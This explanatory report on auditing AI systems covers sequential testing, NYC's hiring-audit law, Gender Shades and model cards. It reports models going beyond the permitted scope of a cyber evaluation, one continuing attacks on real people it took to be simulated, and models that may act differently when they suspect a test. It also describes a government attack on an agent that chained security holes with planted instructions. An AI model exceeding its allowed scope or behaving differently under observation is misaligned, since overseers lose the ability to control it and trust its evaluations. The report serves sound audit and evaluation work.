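Checking results as they come in and stopping once they are good enough can save money, but it makes the stated error rate wrong. For example, an auditor might want to certify that a model fails less than 10% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a model that doesn't qualify. Any of three plans would work: 29 trials with no failures, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 10% has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing each plan on its own, but its chance of passing is higher than 5% if the auditor starts with the first plan and extends the test to the next whenever the model falls short.

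If the auditor tries the 29-trial plan, extends the test to 46 trials if the model doesn't pass, and then to 61 if it still doesn't, the chance of wrongly passing the model at some point is about 9%. Further extensions raise that chance. With a conventional significance test and no limit on how many times the auditor checks the results, the auditor is certain to get a false positive eventually.

Fixing the number of trials in advance solves the problem, but it is a poor way to look for weaknesses, because good testers follow up on what they find. Practitioners often label only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each based on the last. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors a method for working this way while controlling the error rate.

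The method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a model must be right at least 85% of the time on every sizeable group of requests. The auditor suspects that it is right only 70% of the time on some group, and starts with a stake of 1. Each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.30/0.15, or 2. If the model is in fact right 85% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.70 + 0.30 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the model does better, the auditor tends to lose.

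No rule about when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. So the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise an auditor who stopped there would profit on average. An auditor who declares a weakness when the stake reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check the results and whichever group they test next. Seven wrong answers among the first fifteen would take the stake to about 27, which is enough to declare a weakness.

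Showing that a model passes an audit is harder than showing that it fails. To show a pass, Zhou and colleagues test a different hypothesis, that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test of this hypothesis can do better than guessing before the budget runs out. Rejecting the hypothesis after that means the model has passed this particular audit. A pass is evidence that the model is sound in general only if the auditor's search would eventually find any weakness that existed, and Zhou and colleagues warn against broad claims when the auditor is weak.

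They first tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, simulating right and wrong answers so that they could plant a weakness in chemistry. In the most severe case, the simulated model got 25–40% of chemistry questions right, against a required 85%. They ran each condition 100 times with up to 250 questions. An auditor that used earlier answers to decide where to look found the weakness far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. An auditor told where the weakness was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 questions. The fixed plans often passed models that had the weakness. These results accurately described what the audits had found, but could easily mislead a reader about the models.

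The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across its 28 categories and fell below the required 83% in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which ones were weak or which category each case belonged to. The best version of the method, which adjusts its bets as it learns, detected the problem more often and with fewer cases than any other approach that lacked inside knowledge.

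These results are promising for product testing, though both experiments used only an automated auditor, not human testers. They also defined a weakness as poor performance on a group making up at least 5% of requests. Requests for help with nerve agents would fall far below that threshold. And because the auditor searches for hard cases, the results can't be used to estimate how often a typical user will encounter a failure.

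### Weak effort and changed versions

A model may fail at a dangerous task in a test because the tester did not try hard enough. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. A model that succeeds at a task on 2% of attempts will probably look incapable in a test of ten attempts, but somebody who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has an 87% chance of getting one. Better prompts, software tools or fine-tuning may raise the success rate. An auditor should therefore report the effort behind a negative result, including the number of attempts, the tools and the hours of expert work, so that readers can compare it with the effort an attacker might make.

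The model the public gets may also differ from the one the auditor tested. AISI's sandbox tests, for instance, used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. Developers can also change a hosted model's filters or standing instructions without telling users. Brundage and colleagues suggest new reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks on how the live service behaves. Checking for differences is easier with open weights, because the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) that lets anyone confirm their download is the file the auditor tested.

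### Models that notice the test

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is becoming harder to assume. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of episodes, whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test in all those episodes, or that it behaved differently as a result.

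Anthropic has a figure that comes closer to measuring the influence of test awareness. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from the company's automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports these numbers in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

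Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models in their simulations, but thought this might be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5, by contrast, often used bad arguments to conclude that the real people it was attacking were simulated, and continued the attack. They therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since a model that makes this mistake in a test may also make it in real use. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra's results out of one part of the study because it was so aware of the simulation.

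An auditor can lose most of the evidence for a clean result by excluding runs in which the model mentions a possible test. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 runs but mentions a possible test in 96% of them. Only 12 runs remain, and 12 clean runs give an upper bound of 22% on the rate of bad behaviour. Even in those 12, the model may have suspected a test without saying so, because models can increasingly work things out without writing them down. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before.

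More realistic tests help, at least until models learn to recognise them too. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals to deal with awareness of being tested that never appears in the written reasoning. With that access, they can use steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs, to try to suppress the signals associated with being tested. They can then see whether the behaviour gets worse. If it does, the original clean result overstated the model's safety; if it doesn't, the result is more credible, provided the steering removed the awareness.

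### Fine-tuned versions of an open model

Fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so 300 refusals by the original model put no bound on how often a fine-tuned version will fail to refuse. An auditor can't test every fine-tuned version, because many will never be public.

The auditor can instead measure how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards, by training the model on a few ordinary datasets, such as medical texts, and repeating the refusal test after each one. To assess the risk of misuse, it makes more sense to remove the refusals on purpose and test what the model can then do. If it still can't give useful help with a dangerous task after a serious attempt to train it to, that is better evidence than any number of refusals, although a later team with more data or a better method may succeed.

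Auditors can also sample the adapted versions that people actually use. If they draw 60 downloads at random from a hosting site's records, test the version behind each one, and find the safeguards intact every time, the rule of three suggests that at most 5% of downloads are of versions without them. This estimate covers only versions on that site, and each sampled version needs a proper test. The original auditor can publish its test cases and scoring rules to make it cheaper for companies to test their own adapted versions, but published cases can end up in training data, after which a good score on them means little.

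### Testing again after a repair

The same problem arises when a developer fixes a fault. If the auditor hands over the failed requests and then retests with them, a result with no failures may show only that the developer trained the model on those requests. The auditor needs enough new requests of the same kind. If the model failed 2% of the time before the repair, 50 new trials would show no failures 36% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. About 150 trials would bring that chance below 5%.

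The second test should also include legitimate requests that resemble the forbidden ones, such as a security trainer asking how to spot a phishing message, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests. For a hosted model, the auditor should run the second test on the live service. For open weights, the auditor should test the new file and leave the old finding on the record, since people will keep running the old file.

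## What audits have changed

The best-documented repairs after an outside audit come from face analysis. In 2017, for their study *Gender Shades*, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The services classified a person's gender from a photograph, and all three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. A follow-up study measured whether the companies had improved.

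### Face analysis after Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru used the services as any paying developer would, so they needed no help from the companies. They built a set of test photographs with a more even balance of men and women, and of lighter and darker skin, than the usual test sets. In December 2017 they sent the results to the three companies with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published them with the names included.

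Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies missing from the first audit, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a service's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
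|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the results and the others after about six months. The new versions' error rates on darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon's service misjudged 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

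This comparison was not an experiment, because the companies in the first audit were not chosen at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose them partly for their market share. The follow-up added Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because police were using its service. Neither company has a 2017 figure, so nobody knows whether their services were improving too. To isolate the effect of an audit, researchers would have to test, say, forty companies, publish the results for a random twenty, and retest all forty.

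The audit probably caused some of the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates. The 2018 error rates of Amazon and Kairos also fall within the range of the named companies' 2017 rates, as one would expect if the named companies had improved more than otherwise similar competitors. The fact that darker-skinned women gained the most is weaker evidence, because the services already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

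It is less clear how far the repair extended. The companies didn't have the test photographs, but they could have used details in the published study to build a similar set and tune their services to that kind of picture. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only answers for which its service reported more than 99% confidence. It reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while the follow-up measured 16.97%.

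Guessing gender is also only one use of face analysis. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that companies changed their products, but it can't show that fewer people were harmed.

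The audit may also have had wider effects. Campaigners cited it when they pressed companies to stop selling face recognition to police. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. These decisions came during mass protests over race and policing, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

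### New York's law on hiring tools

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and published what they found. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, gives audited employers far more say in the audit. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. In federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

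For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these audits in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching websites and job listings, as an applicant might. The team then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask what it had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice about the tool. Among the 267 then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so other parts of the labour market may differ.

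The data can't show how many of the employers without a posted audit, about 95% of the total, broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not, and each employer judges its own case. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

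In the audits that employers posted, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, in which people in the audit business said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

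Employers have a motive not to post audit results. The fine for failing to post is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a low published ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Employers also omitted a fifth of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups. The city's rules allow this when a group makes up less than 2% of the data.

Public audits have since become more common, with at least 116 available by November 2024. However, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's review covered enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*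 (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the city had found one.

These 17 instances still don't give a rate of non-compliance for the city's employers. The regulator had much the same problem as the students. The Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

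The law has changed some conduct. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it does not use such tools to hire for New York jobs, though it uses them elsewhere. It is not known whether applicants face less discrimination as a result, because the people who replace a tool may be more or less biased than the tool was.

### Repairs to foundation models

The fullest accounts of repairs after outside testing of foundation models come from a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two cases in which government testers examined hosted products.

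In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. It found two security holes that at first seemed useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

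OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day but doesn't mention a retest. A basic retest would have taken little effort. If the attack still worked half the time, five attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time. CAISI would also have needed to try new variations of the attack.

Accounts differ on who initially thought the security holes were unexploitable. OpenAI writes that CAISI did, while CyberScoop, a trade publication, says OpenAI's own engineers did. If CyberScoop is right, the case is stronger evidence for outside testing, because the testers both found something the developer had missed and overturned its judgment.

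OpenAI's other case includes repeated retesting. From May to August 2025 the UK's AISI tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods of getting past safeguards that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

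AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings that had let harmful material through unchecked, fixed faults in how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect forbidden content. AISI then attacked the strengthened system and the process repeated, with meetings roughly every week.

OpenAI reports that AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, which would probably have led to a ban in normal operation. This is better evidence of a repair than a patch alone, but OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after, and is the only source for AISI's opinion. Neither case shows that anyone attempted fewer attacks.

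Brundage and colleagues likewise credit tests by AISI and CAISI with finding safety issues that developers addressed before release. None of these accounts describes a developer postponing a launch because of what outsiders found. OpenAI says it chose not to tie its work with AISI to any single launch, an approach that suits only hosted models. Brundage and colleagues mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight models, but only as an example of growing scrutiny, and they don't report what the review changed.

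On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that the company's models, like Anthropic's Mythos 5, had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. In response, OpenAI described improvements to the safety of such evaluations, including better monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. These steps make the next test safer for outsiders but do not change the models' behaviour.

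### False comfort

A critic could accept all these repairs and still think audits do harm overall by making unsafe products look safe. Financial auditing provides some support for this view. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 in one of the largest accounting frauds in American history, although Arthur Andersen had audited its books. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a valuable client to lose and could end up auditing work it had helped design.

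Problems with financial audits persisted after Congress tightened the rules following Enron. The body that inspects American auditors has repeatedly raised concerns about box-ticking that can miss systemic problems. Brundage and colleagues also describe an "expectations gap" in which the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception.

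They draw a different lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% perceived undue pressure from management. The case is evidence against letting companies certify themselves and for truly independent outside audits.

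These failures show that people can rely on a bad audit, but not that they would be safer without audits, because frauds that audits deter never become scandals. New York's hiring law offers evidence closer to AI. In the published reports, nearly every tool clears the 0.8 threshold, but people who audit the tools say that many do not. The reports could easily mislead an employer choosing software, though neither New York study measured whether they made employers less careful.

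Defenders of audits can answer that audits work when they are published and followed up. Gender Shades had both publication and follow-up, and Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once pressed each to keep up with the others. Repeating the test then showed which faults remained, including IBM's large gap. OpenAI's work with AISI had follow-up but little independent publication, so the safeguards may well have improved, but outsiders can't check by how much. In New York, employers choose whether to publish audits, and nobody has to fix a bad result.

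This reply seems right, but it rests on very few cases, and publication has drawbacks. Some New York employers apparently kept their audits private because a bad number could be used against them in court. If every finding became public immediately, developers might commission easier audits or none. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its systems. Private reporting gives the company time to fix the flaws, and publishing the findings later lets the rest of the industry learn from them.

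Publishing later helps only if the audited company can't quietly drop the report in the meantime. Wright and colleagues suggest changes to the New York law that would make this harder. They would extend it to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the score, and require every audit to go into one public repository in a standard format. A missing audit would then be much stronger evidence of a violation. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, so that a bad result would have consequences under the law itself.

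## Writing a candid limitation statement

The face-analysis audits exposed errors in software that companies were already selling. Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, who worked on those audits, also helped write *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a way for developers to report such errors themselves. Developers would publish a model card with every model they release, explaining in one or two pages what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

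The proposed card has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance (such as skin type or lighting), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results for each group, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended use also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

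Their two sample cards were for small models with one job each, detecting smiles and detecting abusive comments. Foundation models do far more, so their documentation is longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long and covers subjects from hacking and biology to political bias and child safety. A card that long can include much more evidence, but a company that only wants to summarise insurance claims may struggle to find the few pages it needs. Cards are also hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that developers often test different things, and that even on the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

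### Documentation duties in Europe and California

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models a good understanding of the models' "capabilities and limitations". The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to publish only one document, a summary of the training content. The Act's open-source exemption removes the duty to inform downstream developers. The duties become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

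Developers can meet the duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a form to fill in. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency duties, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

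California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and a model card or system card can serve as the report, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

| Rules | Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Summary of training content | The public |
| EU | Intended or prohibited uses, and the kinds of product the model suits | Downstream developers, and authorities on request |
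| EU | Training methods and energy use | Authorities on request |
| California, all frontier developers | Languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | The public |
| California, large frontier developers | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | The public, with some redactions |
| California, large frontier developers | Summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

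Neither set of rules guarantees a useful limitation statement. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has a field for intended or prohibited uses but none for measured failures, so a developer could complete it without reporting any failure rates. Downstream developers can ask for more information, and signatories normally have 14 days to reply. However, recipients must respect the confidentiality of the answer, so the next company with the same question may have to ask again. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but does not require them to.

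### What to include

The statement should begin with the intended uses, naming the task, the users and the setting. Because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list, the developer can list those it has tested.

The statement then lists the uses the developer rules out and gives reasons. In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) review 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies, and stress the value of explaining why a use is inappropriate. An explanation helps readers judge uses the developer never thought of. In the sample card for the smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues rule out detecting emotions because the people who labelled the photographs judged how each face looked, not what the person felt. A company planning to score job applicants' enthusiasm from video can work out from this that the model is unsuitable,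 even though the card doesn't mention hiring.

For each measured failure, readers need to know what counted as a failure, how many cases the developer tried, how often the model failed, and under what conditions. The conditions include the prompt, any connected software, whether filters were on, and how much computing effort the model could use on an answer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra were the highest at any effort setting. Customers who choose a cheaper setting may therefore get worse results. In the same article, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

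The developer should then give results for each group and language, because an average can hide a serious fault. An early version of Perspective API, a tool for flagging abusive comments, performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Mitchell and colleagues showed this in their second sample card by reporting results for each term, both for that version and for a much improved later one. In the introduction to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic says only that output quality varies by language, and it gives its multilingual test results nearly 300 pages later.

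Untested conditions need their own entry, or readers may assume the model passed. Mitchell and colleagues note that their evaluation of a smile detector left out race and skin type, which earlier research had linked to errors in facial analysis software.

The statement should also explain what happens to the safeguards when someone modifies the model. Fine-tuning can weaken them, so the developer of an open-weight model should publish refusal rates from before and after a trial fine-tuning. A hosted model's safeguards can also depend on its system prompt (the standing instructions). Anthropic found that Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own Claude website. A company that reaches the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so it shouldn't assume that this fix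 protects its users.

Readers can identify the tested model by its version number and date. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic specifies which one it used in each test. For open-weight models, developers can add the weight file's cryptographic hash.

Last, the statement should give an address for reporting faults and explain which faults the developer wants to hear about. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a "scope" entry for known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix. For example, a model might have no protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the model processes. Such an entry warns customers and saves people from reporting what the developer already knows. A developer could also use it as an excuse, by putting every awkward fault out of scope.

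### A worked example

"The model may produce inaccurate output" is true of every foundation model, so it gives a customer no reason to do anything differently. Suppose the model lists the drugs and doses in hospital discharge letters, and the customer is a company that makes software for clinics. A more useful statement might look like this (the model and all the figures are invented for illustration):

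> We tested version 2.1, dated 4 May 2026, on 1,200 typed English discharge letters from three British hospitals, using the prompt in Appendix B. Two pharmacists checked each list against its letter. In 36 cases (3%, 95% interval 2.2–4.1%), the list had at least one wrong or missing dose. Of the 300 letters that named ten or more drugs, 24 (8%) had such an error in their lists. In 27 of the 36 cases, a dose was wrong but plausible, and nothing in the output flagged it. We did not test scanned or handwritten letters, letters about children, other languages, or fine-tuned versions of the model. A pharmacist or doctor must check every dose against the letter before anyone acts on the list. The list must not be used to fill in prescriptions automatically.

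The software company can now expect about six faulty lists a day if its customers process 200 similar letters daily. A feature that highlights missing doses would catch at most nine of the 36 faulty lists in the test, so it can't replace the human check. Letters with many drugs deserve the most careful checking, since they made up a quarter of the test letters but two-thirds of the failures. If most of the clinics send scans, the company has to run its own test first or find another model.

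The developer could have made the model look better by reporting only the failure rate on the 900 letters with fewer than ten drugs, which was 1.3% (12 of 900). That statement would have been accurate, but it would have misled a clinic for elderly patients, many of whom take more than ten drugs.

### How much to disclose, where, and under whose name

Publishing the full details of the dosing errors does no harm, because nobody gains by exploiting them. Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to write about, since a precise description could help an attacker. The developer can usually publish the type of harm, the success rate and the attacker's likely effort, but withhold the prompt that works. Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible, which is enough for a customer to know not to rely on them alone. Companies that run the model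 for others may need the missing details to protect their services, and the developer can share these under a confidentiality agreement. Developers have more reason to withhold an attack on open weights, because it will keep working against every copy that nobody repairs.

A single document rarely suits every reader. Winecoff and Bogen found that separate versions can serve different readers better but are harder to maintain, and that too much detail can overwhelm people while too little leaves out what they need. OpenAI published a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra alongside the full system card. Separate versions may contradict each other, and even a single document can contradict itself. The Fable 5 card originally rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" in its executive summary but "very low" in the detailed section. It is safer to keep one master record of the findings and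 draw every shorter version from it.

Some warnings should also appear on the screen. A nurse using the clinic software will probably never see the model card, but she could act on a reminder beside the list to check the doses. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control that screen, so it can only supply the wording and ask downstream developers to display it.

Anthropic's original card for Fable 5 disclosed a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. The programmer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out that users would not be able to tell when this was happening. A researcher who got a poor answer could not know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had intervened. On 11 June, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a different safeguard,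 which passes such requests to one of its Opus models. Because the original card had disclosed the first safeguard, outsiders were at least able to find the problem and object.

Several people should help write the statement, with one person accountable for it. Respondents to a survey in Hugging Face's *Appendix* thought model cards were best when people in different roles contributed, since only the model's developers can supply the technical details and others know more about ethical questions. The accountable person should sign the statement, and should have seen all the test results and have the power to delay the release. A head of testing who reports to the sales department would be a poor choice.

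### Pressures against candour

A developer that publishes a 3% failure rate can lose business to a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's model fails more often. Customers often can't tell which model is better because developers test different things.

Lawyers may also advise against specific admissions. If a patient is hurt, a published failure rate could help show that the developer knew of the fault, much as New York employers feared that their own audits would be used against them. But a warning can also help the developer, who can argue that the clinic knew the risk. A vague warning offers some of that protection while admitting less than a specific one, which may be one reason why "the model may produce inaccurate output" is so common.

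Deadlines add to the problem, because the last tests often finish just before release and limitations take time to write up. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, a study of eight people, respondents found the sections on uses, limitations and risks the hardest to write. That may help explain why *AI Model Cards*, by Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, found explicitly stated limitations in only 38 of 90 prominent model cards.

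OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Companies that chose the model before the update did so without that warning.

### Checks on the statement

An outside reviewer can challenge the draft before release, while changes are still easy to make. The reviewer needs both the draft and a list of every test the developer ran, because a reader can't spot an omitted result from the text alone. The Fable 5 card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. This may help catch inconsistencies, but it is no substitute for a reviewer from outside the company.

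If the model has had an independent audit, the reviewer can check that the statement includes each of the audit's findings. Any difference between the audit's figures and those in the statement needs an explanation, such as IBM's choice to count only the most confident answers when it tested its own face software.

A public record of corrections lets readers see what the developer got wrong and when. In the changelog of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic explained on 25 June that it had changed the risk rating in the summary to match the detailed section, which shows it was fixing a mismatch, not reassessing the risk. It also admitted that it had produced the published scores for one benchmark before making a scoring change it had described. Signatories to the EU code must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but don't have to publish them. Corrections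 have less effect for open-weight models, because people who copied the card along with the weights may never see them.

False statements can also be illegal. In California, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Before the bill passed, legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted statements that developers made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California State Assembly. The ban wouldn't cover our fictional dosing model unless its errors amounted to a catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a false failure rate would fall under other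 laws, such as those on consumer protection.

A dispute over OpenAI shows how hard it can be to decide whether a required statement is missing. SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026, OpenAI published one in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

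OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and says the May document explains how its existing practices meet the legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for hacking, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy doesn't assess at all.

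Whatever the attorney general decides, the case points to a weakness in the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies can choose their own rules and only have to follow the ones they choose. A developer that promises four specific ratings therefore faces more legal risk than one that promises to consider risks "as appropriate", which gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

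## Whether limitation statements are complete, read and acted on

A limitation statement prevents harm only if the developer includes the failures that matter and somebody then reads, understands and acts on it. The largest studies examine what developers include, probably because anyone can count what is on a public web page, whereas learning what readers did requires observing them at work.

### How many developers state limitations

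In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards described the training, but only 17% had a section on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section.

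About 7% of all models on the site, including those without cards, had stated limitations. The situation was better for most users than this figure suggests, because models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Many of the limitations sections were of little use, though. Among those for the most downloaded models, 89% contained a disclaimer, but only about half described a limit of the training data, and about half described a limit of the model itself. These percentages come from fewer than forty cards. A clinic that reads a disclaimer such as "not intended for production" learns that it should be careful, but not what to be careful about.

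A keyword search can also mistake an empty template for a filled-in section. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, therefore removed placeholder text such as "More information needed" before counting. Of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024, 15.9% had an evaluation and 2.2% had any account of risks or limitations. Individuals had uploaded about 88% of these models, and only about 5% supported an app on the site, so the 2.2% figure mostly reflects hobby projects that few people build on.

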